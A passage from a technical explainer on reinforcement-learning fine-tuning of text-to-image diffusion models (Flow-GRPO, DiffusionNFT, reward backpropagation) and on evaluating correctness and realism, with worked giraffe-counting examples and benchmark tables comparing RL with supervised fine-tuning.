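The extra removal should offset the new noise. If the starting noise has a standard deviation of 1, the noise left at t = 0.4 should have a standard deviation of 0.4. The extra removal reduces the old noise to 0.351, and the new noise has a standard deviation of 0.221. The two are independent, so their variances add, and the total standard deviation is √(0.351² + 0.221²) = 0.415. Without the extra removal, it would be 0.457. The remaining excess over 0.4 comes from taking such a large step, and it vanishes as the steps get shorter.

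In that limit, the two samplers have the same marginal distributions, meaning that the half-finished pictures at every t have exactly the same distribution as under the ODE, even though individual pictures take different paths. Liu and colleagues prove this with the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability density p changes over time. Random noise adds a spreading term, ½σ²∇²p, to this equation. The gradient ∇ log p points towards more probable pictures, and the spreading term acts like a flow in the opposite direction, so a suitable change to the velocity cancels it. For straight-line flows, ∇ log p is minus the estimated noise divided by t. The network already supplies that estimate, so it needs no retraining before RL starts. With 40 steps, pictures from the two samplers look indistinguishable.

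Liu and colleagues set σₜ = a √(t / (1 − t)), which makes the noise strongest early on, when the layout is not yet settled, and weaker towards the end. The developer chooses only the noise level a.

### Limiting each update

Generating pictures is expensive, so developers like to make several updates from each batch. After the first update, however, the network is no longer the one that made the pictures. The method corrects for this with the ratio

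ρ = (probability of the step under the new network) / (probability under the old one)

If an update moves the prediction for the pixel above from 0.471 to 0.481, the value the pixel actually took, 0.582, becomes about 2% more probable, so ρ is 1.02. A picture has thousands of such values and their ratios multiply, so small changes compound quickly.

If the ratio strays too far from 1, the old pictures no longer say much about the new network. Flow-GRPO therefore limits what the model can gain from each step. It maximises the average, over all pictures and steps, of

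min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − h, 1 + h) · A )

minus a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting version. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − h to 1 + h with the nearest end of that range. If h were 0.2, a picture with an advantage of 0.97 would stop rewarding the model once the step had become 20% more probable. For the picture with −1.94, the gain would stop once the step had become 20% less probable. If an update goes the wrong way, for example by making a good step much less probable, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the model still has a reason to go back.

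The limit works less well as training goes on. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes a follow-up, GRPO-Guard, whose developers found that the average ratio drifts below 1. High-scoring steps then rarely reach the upper limit, which presumably lets them pull the model further than intended. GRPO-Guard divides each ratio by the average to bring the average back to 1.

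In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out what the update does when several pictures branch from the same half-finished one. The update multiplies the random noise in each branch by that branch's advantage, averages the results, and moves the network's own step in that direction. For example, if noise that split one blurry shape into two tended to produce the right number of giraffes, the network learns to make that change itself.

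### Settings that mattered

Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps to generate images during training and kept the usual 40 for the finished model. This made training more than four times faster on all three of their tasks (object prompts, written text and human preference) without lowering the final reward. Cutting to 5 steps did not consistently speed up training further and sometimes slowed it down.

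The 10-step pictures are worse, with shifted colours and blurred details. They still work for training because each advantage comes from comparing pictures that share these defects, and a blurry picture of four giraffes still scores higher than a blurry picture of three. The detector must still recognise the giraffes, so it makes sense to look at a batch of training pictures before starting a long run. The average reward in the training log is also based on these rough pictures, so the developer needs a separate test with the 40-step sampler to find out how good the model has become.

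Liu and colleagues varied the noise level on the text task:

| Noise level a | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Too little exploration, and the reward rises slowly |
| 0.7 | Fast improvement; the setting they adopted |
| 1.0 | No further benefit |
| Much higher | Ruined pictures, zero reward and a failed run |

In the pixel example, lowering a from 0.7 to 0.1 would shrink the random part of the step from 0.221 to 0.032, leaving little difference between pictures to compare. When a is too high, every sign is unreadable and scores 0, so no picture in a group scores higher than another and the model can't recover. Zheng and colleagues show that a = √2, about 1.4, corresponds to the noisiest sampler in the standard family, so 0.7 is about half the maximum.

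Liu and colleagues kept the other settings the same for every task, except for the strength of the KL penalty. They generated pictures at 512 × 512 pixels and trained only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), but still used 24 NVIDIA A800 GPUs. Zheng and colleagues, who copied most of this set-up, generated and scored 1,152 pictures per round, 24 for each of 48 prompts.

Classifier-free guidance adds computation. The sampler runs the network once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium depends heavily on guidance, scoring 0.63 on GenEval with it and 0.24 without it. Keeping guidance on during RL means running and training both predictions.

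### The same credit for every step

Flow-GRPO gives every step in generating a picture the same advantage. The −1.94 for the picture of eight giraffes applies both to the early steps that laid out eight shapes and to the late steps that may have rendered the coats well. Good coats also appear in pictures with the right number of giraffes, so the undeserved penalty should average out, but only over many pictures.

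Many follow-ups try to assign credit more precisely. According to Liu, He and Li, DenseGRPO takes the model's estimate of the final picture at each step, scores it, and credits the step with the change in score. TreeGRPO generates several pictures from the same half-finished one, so any difference in their scores must come from the later steps. It trains 2.4 times faster. MixGRPO adds noise only within a short window of steps, which moves along during training, and uses a fast deterministic sampler for the rest. Its fastest version cuts training time by 71%.

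When the reward counts objects, such as giraffes, branching looks safer than scoring unfinished pictures, because a detector trained on sharp photographs may not find any in a blurred early estimate.

### DiffusionNFT

Diffusion negative-aware fine-tuning, a method from Zheng and colleagues, does not use step probabilities. It trains on finished pictures with almost the same loss as pre-training.

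A round begins as before: the model makes a group of pictures for each prompt, and the reward program scores them. Any sampler will do, including a deterministic one. The method then turns each reward into a weight between 0 and 1:

w = 0.5 + 0.5 × clip( (reward − group mean) / Z, −1, 1 )

Z sets the scale and can be, for example, the standard deviation of the rewards across all prompts. If Z were 0.344, the two correct giraffe pictures would each get a weight of 0.99, the pictures with three and five giraffes 0.62 each, the one with two 0.26, and the one with eight 0.

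Next, the method adds noise to each finished picture and computes the correct velocity v, exactly as in pre-training. Researchers call this direction, from picture to noise, the forward process. Flow-GRPO works on the reverse process, from noise to picture. The DiffusionNFT loss for one picture has a positive and a negative part:

w ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − w) ‖v⁻ − v‖²

v⁺ = (1 − β) v_old + β v_new

v⁻ = (1 + β) v_old − β v_new

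v_old is the prediction of the model that made the pictures, v_new is the prediction of the model in training, and β is a setting. With β = 1, v⁺ is the new prediction, so the positive part is the SFT loss multiplied by w. The negative part then uses 2v_old − v_new, the mirror image of the new prediction across the old one. Training the mirror image to match a bad picture pushes the new prediction away from that picture.

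Suppose the old model predicts a velocity of 0.8 for some pixel, and the correct velocity for a training picture is 0.9. If the picture is good, training pulls the new prediction up towards 0.9. If the picture is bad, training instead pulls the new prediction's mirror image around 0.8 up towards 0.9, which pushes the prediction itself down towards 0.7.

At the first update, when the new and old models are identical, the two parts combine into a single pull of strength 2w − 1. For the giraffes this gives 0.97, 0.24, 0.24, −0.49, 0.97 and −1. These are the Flow-GRPO advantages, except that the last one is limited to −1. DiffusionNFT is therefore very close to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own pictures, with the bad ones counting negatively. The mirror image is still useful, because a plain SFT loss with a negative weight has no minimum, so the model could keep lowering it forever by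 making its prediction worse. With the mirror image, the push stops at a definite value, 0.7 in the example.

When Zheng and colleagues removed the negative part, the reward collapsed almost at once. However, the SFT baseline of Liu and colleagues, which learned only from the best picture in each group, did improve over time. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the use of guidance, so it's hard to say why their results differed.

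DiffusionNFT is also sensitive to how quickly the model that generates the images is updated to match the one being trained. Replacing its weights completely after every round brought fast progress and then collapse, while using a blend of 90% old weights and 10% new ones made training too slow. Zheng and colleagues start with quick replacement and gradually raise the share of old weights to 50%. On the text task, the reward got close to 1 within 100 rounds but was unstable, so they let that share rise to 99.9%.

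Picture quality matters more here than in Flow-GRPO because the pictures serve as training targets as well as being ranked. Deterministic samplers gave better results than noisy ones, especially with PickScore as the reward. Zheng and colleagues used 10 sampling steps when comparing speed, but 40 for the model meant to produce the best-looking pictures.

They report training 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO across four tasks. Their best-known comparison has DiffusionNFT going from 0.24 to 0.98 on GenEval within 1,000 rounds, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. That Flow-GRPO run used guidance and the DiffusionNFT run did not. Zheng and colleagues also started both methods from the same model without guidance:

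| Reward | Flow-GRPO | DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.97 after 4,000 rounds | 0.98 after 1,000 |
| Text accuracy | 0.96 after 1,000 | 0.97 after 150 |
| PickScore | 23.62 after 4,000 | 24.03 after 2,000 |

In this fairer comparison, DiffusionNFT needs from half to about a seventh as many rounds as Flow-GRPO. The two GenEval-trained models did about equally well on scorers that were not part of the reward. The Flow-GRPO model scored slightly higher on ImageReward and the DiffusionNFT model slightly higher on Aesthetic Score, so DiffusionNFT seems to be mainly a faster way to get a similar model.

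### Backpropagation through the reward

If the reward is a neural network, such as HPS, training can skip trial and error. Backpropagation computes how to change each pixel to raise the score, then carries this information back through the denoising steps to the image generator's weights. Most hand-written rules don't allow this, although average brightness would. Counts and edit distances change in whole steps, so a tiny change to a pixel almost never affects them. Fan and colleagues rejected the approach for large models because backpropagating through every step takes a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable. One version of DRaFT, a method that Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) review in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, goes back through only the last few steps, but by then the layout of a picture is mostly settled. The approach is also fragile. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware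 Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) compare its failures to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image fool a classifier. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS and measured how sharply the score fell when they altered the pictures slightly. The sharper the drop, the worse the pictures did on two other preference models, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. Their remedy trains on approximately the lowest score in a small neighbourhood around each picture and around the model's weights. With AlignProp, another backpropagation method, it raised ImageReward from 0.03 to 0.53 and also raised HPS. The evidence comes almost entirely from preference models, since the human study had only 17 raters.

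### What each method needs

| | Flow-GRPO | DiffusionNFT | Reward backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Any program | Any program | Must be differentiable |
| Sampler in training | Must add noise | Any | Must let gradients through |
| Kept from each rollout | Every denoising step | Finished picture and score | Intermediate calculations for the steps it trains |
| Main cost | Many rounds of generation, often with guidance | Generating good pictures, plus a second prediction from the old model | Memory |
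| Main weakness | Same credit for every step | Collapse if the picture-making model changes too fast | Exploits flaws in the reward network |

For a reward based on a detector or text reader, the realistic options are Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT and their many descendants. Liu, He and Li report that over 200 papers build on Flow-GRPO. Several of these have moved towards ordinary training losses, as DiffusionNFT did. Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) multiplies the flow-matching loss by the advantage, and its developers report a 24-fold speed-up over Flow-GRPO. They also prove that DDPO's objective is equivalent to a denoising loss with noisier targets.

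These speed-ups come from separate experiments, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the methods. A more informative study, which Liu, He and Li list as GRPO-ELBO-ODE, separately varied the training objective, the sampler and the way of estimating probabilities. How probabilities were estimated mattered most. Using the ordinary denoising loss as a stand-in for the probability of a whole picture beat using step-by-step probabilities in nearly every combination. The best set-up raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU hours, 4.6 times more efficiently than Flow-GRPO. This suggests that much of the gain comes from dropping step-by-step probabilities, whichever method does it.

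As of late 2026, GRPO is still used to train large models. The verl-omni recipe for Qwen-Image uses Flow-GRPO, and Ma and colleagues describe a larger GRPO system behind Qwen-Image-2.0-RL. Its developers combine several rewards for each task, filter the prompts and adjust the reward scale for each category. They train separate specialists for generating and editing pictures, then train a single model to reproduce the specialists' velocities. On the developers' own benchmark, the overall score rose from 55.2 to 57.8, and the model's rating in head-to-head comparisons rose from 1115 to 1193. On the usual Elo scale, a 78-point gap means the trained model would win about 61% of comparisons with the model it started from.

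## Measuring realism and task correctness separately

A developer needs measurements other than the reward to tell whether the images got better. It is best to choose them before training starts, because out of a dozen metrics a few will probably rise by luck, and a developer who chooses afterward may be tempted to report only those.

A single overall score can rise while one of its parts falls. On WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades each image, consistency with the prompt makes up 70% of the total, realism 20% and aesthetics 10%. A gain of 0.03 in consistency is therefore enough to hide a drop of 0.10 in realism. Averaging realism and aesthetics can also hide a drop in realism. When Hong and colleagues trained the larger Janus-Pro-7B with HPS as the reward, aesthetics rose from 0.55 to 0.65 and realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47, so their average rose slightly.

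### Correctness on unseen prompts

A correctness test runs the checker on images from prompts the model never trained on, at minimum new prompts from the training templates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PromptRL*, also had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. With the reworded prompts, the GenEval score fell from 0.92 to 0.81 for a Flow-GRPO model and from 0.88 to 0.77 for a DiffusionNFT model, while it rose from 0.58 to 0.63 for Stable Diffusion 3 without RL. The trained models still scored higher, but the rewording cut their lead by about half.

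Liu and colleagues had reported 0.95 for Flow-GRPO. Wang and colleagues' figure may be lower because they used 20 sampling steps instead of 40 and larger images than Flow-GRPO was trained on. A fair comparison needs the same sampler settings for every model.

The score also varies by chance. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates the random error with one image per prompt at 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. Averaging four images per prompt halves it. Both scores in a comparison contain this error, so two Stable Diffusion checkpoints need to differ by about 3.6 points with one image per prompt, or just under 2 with four, for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

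### Why GenEval no longer matches human judgement

The checker itself can become outdated. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected 23,226 human judgements of GenEval images from eight generators. These are six of them, with the original prompts:

| Generator | GenEval score | Share people judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
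| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The two columns nearly agree for the oldest models but differ by 17.7 points for Gemini. GenEval's ranking is also wrong, with Gemini behind Bagel and Qwen-Image, while people rank it first.

GenEval's detector has stayed the same while generated images have changed. It was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a dining table that looked different, the detector labelled it a bench. CLIP, which GenEval uses to judge colours, has also become less reliable on newer images. Separately, the position rule compares bounding boxes, so it can fail a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the boxes overlap too much.

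Human judgments also confirm that the prompts have become too easy. Given more detailed versions of the prompts, each of the four best generators produced images that people judged correct at least 94.8% of the time.

This makes very high scores hard to interpret. PromptRL, which trains an image generator together with a language model that rewrites its prompts, raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.97. Like Flow-GRPO, which reached 0.95, it used GenEval's own checks as the reward, so its score isn't an independent measure of correctness. The same checker gave Gemini only 0.75 for images that people nearly always accepted. Some of PromptRL's gain could come from drawing objects in ways the detector recognizes more easily, and we can't tell how much from the score alone.

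### What GenEval 2 changed

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts with 3 to 10 elements each. For example, "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven: two counts, two attributes, two objects and a relation. Half of the 40 objects come from outside COCO, and counts go up to seven. In the human study, the best generator got every element right in 35.8% of images.

The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, uses one question per element to test the image with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, and records the model's probability for the right answer. The ordinary average of these probabilities measures how many elements are right. The geometric mean, which a single low value pulls down further, is meant to measure whether the image matches the whole prompt.

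Suppose six of the seven elements get 0.95 and the count of cows gets 0.10. The ordinary average is 0.83 and the geometric average is 0.69. A person would mark the image wrong, so Soft-TIFA scores tend to be higher than human ones. Gemini scored 44.6% with Soft-TIFA and 31.0% with human raters. Soft-TIFA is better for ranking images than for estimating how many are correct. A randomly chosen correct image gets a higher score than an incorrect one 94.5% of the time.

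Vision-language judges can also become outdated. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen models as judges, using a single question about the whole prompt. Each model agreed less with people about images from generators released after it. Asking about one element of the prompt at a time reduced the problem, though it may return as generators change further.

GenEval 2 has already become a training target. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generated 20,000 training prompts from its templates and included its score in the reward. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval 2 score rose from 12.4 to between 39.9 and 51.6, depending on the training method. For models trained this way, GenEval 2 has the same limitation that GenEval has for PromptRL.

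### Held-out scorers on general prompts

Developers check for damage outside the task by generating images from unrelated prompts and rating them with scorers that were not part of the reward. *TDM-R1* (2026) uses a common set of scorers (Aesthetic Score, DeQA, ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward) on images generated from DrawBench, a varied collection of prompts.

These scorers take little enough compute to run on every checkpoint, which helps because the trend can reverse. When Ping and colleagues trained FLUX.2-klein on GenEval 2 alone, PickScore, HPS and CLIP scores on general prompts first rose and then fell. Anyone who measured only once, early in the run, would have seen what looked like a general improvement.

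PickScore, HPS and Aesthetic Score are all built on CLIP, so they may miss the same flaws. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent scorers, and HPS is a poor independent check on a model trained with PickScore.

### The 202-pair test

Hong and colleagues tested whether such scorers detect visible defects at all. They collected 202 pairs of images, each matching a clean image with one from the same prompt that people had marked as defective. They then measured how often each scorer gave the clean image the higher score, counting ties as half.

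| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM (vision-language model judging prompt match) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
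| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

Guessing on 202 pairs would usually give an accuracy between 43% and 57%. HPS and DeQA are within that range. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA are below it, so they tended to score the defective image higher. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", HPS scored the clean image 0.280 and the defective one 0.299. DeQA's result is surprising, since it is supposed to measure distortion. It may respond more to blur and noise than to misshapen objects.

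The detector's many ties make sense, because a deformed bird can still be correctly placed above a pair of scissors. When the detector scored the two images in a pair differently, it was right 46 times out of 59, but it did so in fewer than a third of the pairs.

Suppose training raises the share of images with visible defects from 10% to 40%. A team that watches only HPS and a detector score might see both stay flat or rise, and Aesthetic Score could improve too. ImageReward is a better warning, but it still got 62 pairs wrong, and brighter colours or a closer match to the prompt could raise its score by more than the defects lower it. Steady held-out scores are therefore poor evidence that realism has not declined, though a falling score is still a good reason to look at the images.

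A team can repeat this test with images from its own model. Hong and colleagues' purpose-built defect detector got 80%, much better than the usual scorers.

### Blind human comparisons

In a blind comparison, people see two images for the same prompt and choose one without knowing which model made each. This is the most direct way to measure realism, provided people are asked which image looks more realistic.

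*An Empirical Study and Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) told raters to follow their personal preference and suggested image quality, match to the prompt and aesthetics as criteria. This measures overall preference, so a model could win through nicer colours alone. *Alchemist* (2025) asks separately about relevance to the prompt, aesthetic quality, complexity and defects, and takes the majority vote of three trained raters on each pair. For *Seedream 2.0* (2025), experts judged prompt match, structure and aesthetics on 240 prompts. In English, its model came first for structure and second for the other two, a difference an overall vote would not have shown.

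Asking separate questions also helps raters judge each quality on its own. Kamath and colleagues needed to know only whether an image matched its prompt, but they also asked whether the objects were well formed, which helped raters keep complaints about quality out of their answers about correctness.

If the prompts ask for photographs, three questions cover the qualities that matter here:

- Which image matches the prompt better?
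- Which looks more like a real photograph, with fewer defects?
- Which is more attractive?

Many studies are too small to detect a moderate loss of realism. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found that only 20 of 37 papers used human raters, many with fewer than 100 samples per model. *Alchemist* uses a two-sided binomial test, which calculates how likely a result would be if the two models were equally good. At the usual 5% threshold, a model must win at least 61 of 100 comparisons, or 221 of 400, for the difference to be significant. If the true win rate is 55%, a study needs about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study of 100 pairs can therefore find no significant difference even when realism has declined.

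People also make mistakes. They get tired, their standards shift, and they may judge the realism of an attractive image too leniently. Practice pairs help with the shifting standards, and raters in the 2024 study judged 30 of them before the 400 that followed. Raters who compare one pair at a time also have trouble noticing when a model keeps producing the same picture.

### Vision-language models as judges

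A vision-language model can answer the same questions about thousands of images, but less reliably than people. *UniGenBench++* (2025) compared a Gemini judge with the human consensus on 1,200 items and found that they differed on 168 (14%). Individual people differed from the consensus about 5% of the time. Over half of Gemini's disagreements concerned composition and relations between objects, which many hand-designed rewards train, so people should recheck a sample of its verdicts on these.

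Narrow questions can catch changes that no general score measures. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, a vision-language model answers four yes-or-no questions about every test image to detect visual styles that the prompt didn't request. A team worried that training makes a model add sunsets could take the prompts that don't mention them, ask whether each image shows one, and compare the rate with the starting model's.

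*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) distinguishes gradual drift from faults that a judge can find in one image, such as garbled text that nobody asked for. To detect drift, the judge needs to see the trained model's image next to the starting model's image for the same prompt.

The judge should come from a different model family than the reward. Qwen3-VL-8B is the judge in Soft-TIFA and the text reward in the verl-omni recipe for Qwen-Image, so using it for both would carry the reward's mistakes into the evaluation. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* scores one of its benchmarks with both Qwen3-VL-8B and a model from another family, InternVL3.5-38B. Kamath and colleagues also recommend open models, because a company can change or withdraw a closed one and make old scores impossible to reproduce.

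A judge can leave some images undecided. The checker in *EPIC* counts objects at a strict and a lenient confidence level. If the requested number lies between the two counts, the checker marks the image as uncertain. An evaluation could have people judge those images.

### Cheap warning signs

Simple pixel statistics can reveal drift before anyone organises a human study. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, track five of them, with the red, green and blue values (R, G, B) between 0 and 1:

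| Statistic | Calculation for one image |
|---|---|
| Brightness | Average of 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B |
| Saturation | Average of (largest channel − smallest channel) / largest channel |
| Contrast | Standard deviation of pixel brightness |
| Colourfulness | √(σ₁² + σ₂²) + 0.3 √(μ₁² + μ₂²) |
| Whiteness | Average of the smallest channel |

For colourfulness, σ₁ and μ₁ are the standard deviation and average of R − G across the image, and σ₂ and μ₂ are the same for (R + G)/2 − B. An orange pixel with R, G and B values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 has a brightness of 0.66, a saturation of 0.67 and a whiteness of 0.3.

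Beltran-Velez and colleagues averaged each statistic over 3,000 images per checkpoint, always generated from the same starting noise, and compared the results with 3,000 real photographs. When they trained harder on ImageReward, the images became noticeably brighter and whiter. A hand-written rule may push images in another direction, so a large change either way should be checked. The photographs should show subjects similar to those in the generated images, since some scenes, such as snow, are naturally bright. None of these statistics would detect errors in anatomy, such as an animal with a fifth leg.

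Near-identical images from different seeds are another warning sign. Wang and colleagues measured this as the average CLIP similarity between images made from the same prompt. On their example prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.58 to 0.72 and FLUX.1-dev scored 0.92 to 0.93 before any RL. No single threshold suits both models, so it is more useful to compare each fine-tuned model with its own starting model.

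### A protocol to copy

The sizes below are reasonable starting points, not standards.

Before training:

1. Set aside 300 task prompts that are not in the training set, a reworded copy of each, and 200 general prompts. Fix the sampler settings and four seeds per prompt, and save the starting model's images.
2. Choose a correctness checker, a vision-language judge and two or three held-out scorers. Apart from the checker, none should share a model with the reward. Test the judge and scorers on about 200 pairs of clean and defective images, and don't rely on any that score near 50% to detect defects.
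3. Write down what counts as success. For example, correctness on the reworded prompts must rise by at least 5 points, and the trained model must win at least half of 400 realism comparisons. Winning exactly half would make a true win rate below 45% unlikely.

At every saved checkpoint:

4. Plot correctness, each held-out scorer, the five pixel statistics and the similarity between seeds on separate charts. Look at 50 random images next to the starting model's.

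After training:

5. Show people 400 pairs from the starting and trained models, in random left-right order, with three raters per pair. Ask about prompt match, realism and attractiveness separately, and report three results.
6. Have people recheck 200 of the correctness checker's verdicts on the trained model's images, half of them passes and half failures.

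## Choosing between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Few published comparisons of RL and SFT would meet that protocol. Only two of the five described here had people rate the images, and SFT usually trained the model on images it had generated itself. RL won all five comparisons, but it is less clear how much of its lead comes from weak SFT baselines and whether the lead extends to realism.

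### The first comparison

In 2023, Fan and colleagues used both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately on each of four prompts, including "Four wolves in the park" and "A dog on the moon". The reward was ImageReward, a preference model. Both methods used a KL penalty and 20,000 images, which were generated in advance for SFT and during training for RL.

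RL reached a higher ImageReward than SFT on the training prompts. The SFT images often had over-saturated colours, and their Aesthetic Score was lower than that of the RL images and sometimes lower than before training. Eight people compared sets of four images without knowing which model had made them, and preferred the RL images for both prompt match and quality.

This test measured both correctness and something close to realism, which later studies rarely do. But it was small, with 40 images per prompt from each model, and raters saw only images generated from the training prompts. The reward, ImageReward, was also learned, and unlike a counting rule, it partly rewards attractive images.

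### What Flow-GRPO gained

The best-known results with hand-designed rewards come from Liu and colleagues, who trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO. One model learned from GenEval's checks and another from the edit-distance rule for text:

| Task | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 24% | 99% |
| Counting | 50% | 95% |
| Two objects, each with its own colour | 52% | 86% |
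| Two objects | 78% | 99% |
| Colour of one object | 81% | 92% |
| One object | 98% | 100% |
| GenEval overall | 63% | 95% |
| Text accuracy | 59% | 92% |

Position, which had the most training prompts, improved most. Giving each of two objects its own colour remained the hardest task.

Other researchers have reproduced these gains. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) re-ran Flow-GRPO and reached 97% on GenEval and 96% on text. Image quality was less consistent. On general prompts, the text model of Liu and colleagues had a DeQA score of 4.07 before training and 4.06 after, while the text model in the re-run scored only 3.46. The gain in correctness seems easy to repeat, and the loss in quality depends more on the details of the run.

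These figures compare RL with no further training at all. To compare it with other methods, Liu and colleagues generated groups of images as in Flow-GRPO and changed only what the model learned from each group:

| Method | What the model learns from a group |
|---|---|
| SFT | To reproduce the best image |
| Reward-weighted regression | To reproduce every image, with more weight on the better ones |
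| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | To make the best image more likely relative to the worst |
| Flow-GRPO | To make each image more or less likely, according to its advantage |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reward-weighted regression and DPO each had an offline version, in which the starting model generated all the images, and an online version, which switched to generating them with the latest model every 40 steps. Flow-GRPO beat all of them by a wide margin, both on GenEval-style prompts and with PickScore as the reward. Online DPO came second. SFT and DPO improved over time, but reward-weighted regression did not.

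A small calculation suggests why. Reward-weighted regression uses a softmax to weight the pictures in a group, so each picture's weight is proportional to e raised to its score. For the six giraffe pictures, a plain softmax gives each correct picture a weight of 0.22, each picture with three or five giraffes 0.17, the one with two 0.13 and the one with eight 0.08. The model still learns to reproduce all six, in proportions close to those it already produces.

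Liu and colleagues report this comparison as curves of the task score. The curves are good evidence about correctness and preference scores, but they provide no information about realism.

### Distinct faces in half the time

DisCo is Borse and colleagues' method for generating pictures of groups of people. To compare RL with online SFT, they trained Flux-Dev with each, using the same prompts and the same gradual increase in difficulty. For SFT, they used the highest-scoring image from each group of generated images as the example to reproduce.

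| Model | Images in which all faces are distinct | HPS v2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux-Dev before training | 48.2% | 31.7 | none |
| Online SFT | 73.0% | 31.0 | 33 hours |
| DisCo (RL) | 98.6% | 33.4 | 13 hours |

SFT took two and a half times as long to train as RL and achieved about half the gain. It also slightly lowered the HPS v2 score, even though the reward used to select its training examples included HPS v3, a newer version of the same preference model.

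However, the comparison leaves out the share of images with the right number of people, which matters because faces are easier to keep distinct in smaller groups. Borse and colleagues also point out that SFT couldn't use their reward for variety across a group of images, because it treats each image separately. Some of RL's lead may therefore come from a reward that suits RL better.

The study measured correctness and preference. Its 25 participants compared 22 pairs of images, each with one image from DisCo and one from the base Flux-Dev model, and chose the image whose faces looked less alike. They didn't see the SFT model's images or rate realism.

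### People preferred the RL images

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, asked people to compare an RL model with an SFT model. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 with Adv-GRPO, whose reward is a network that learns to distinguish the generator's images from a set of reference images. Three experts judged each pair of images, on 100 prompts. The RL model won more than 70% of the comparisons for aesthetics and for image quality, a lead that is unlikely to be due to chance. The raters understood image quality as fidelity, sound structure and freedom from visible defects, which is close to perceived realism.

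The automatic scores published alongside this result are misleading. They show RL ahead of SFT by 22.78 to 21.60 on PickScore and by 0.91 to 0.68 on text accuracy. But these RL scores are identical to those of two other models that Mao and colleagues trained, one directly for PickScore and the other for text. The model that people judged scored 21.90 and 0.69. Its text was therefore hardly more accurate than the SFT model's, and its advantage was mostly in how the images looked.

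A hand-designed reward can't be expected to give the same result. The Adv-GRPO reward measures how closely images resemble good reference images, so it trains the model to make better-looking images. In the same study, training with Flow-GRPO on the text rule produced images that raters judged worse than the starting model's in both aesthetics and quality. Mao and colleagues also don't describe what data they trained the SFT model on or for how long.

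A more recent paper, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), compares the two methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. Its SFT baseline repeatedly generates images, filters them by reward and fine-tunes on those that remain. RL with a reward combining prompt match and PickScore beat this baseline on both generators. A Gemini model judged the images by one set of criteria covering prompt match, text and overall quality. A win could come from any of these, so the result doesn't show which method's images looked more real.

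### Why RL might do better

One likely reason is that RL always gives feedback on the model's current mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that online DPO beat offline DPO, which fits this explanation.

*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a more direct test. It concerns a model that looks at its own image, writes an instruction for editing it, and then makes the edit. The researchers took 154 images that had failed GenEval's checks and changed only the instruction, keeping the network that carried out the edit and its random noise the same:

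| Source of the editing instruction | Share of failed images repaired |
|---|---|
| The original prompt, repeated | 20.5% |
| Model after SFT | 21.4% |
| A rule that spells out every requirement | 27.6% |
| Model after RL | 48.4% |

SFT taught the model to write instructions that worked no better than repeating the prompt. With RL, the model practised on its own failed images and learned which instructions fixed them. Most of the RL model's advantage over repeating the prompt came from prompts about counts, positions and pairs of objects. Because this result is about written instructions, a generator that only produces images may benefit less from RL.

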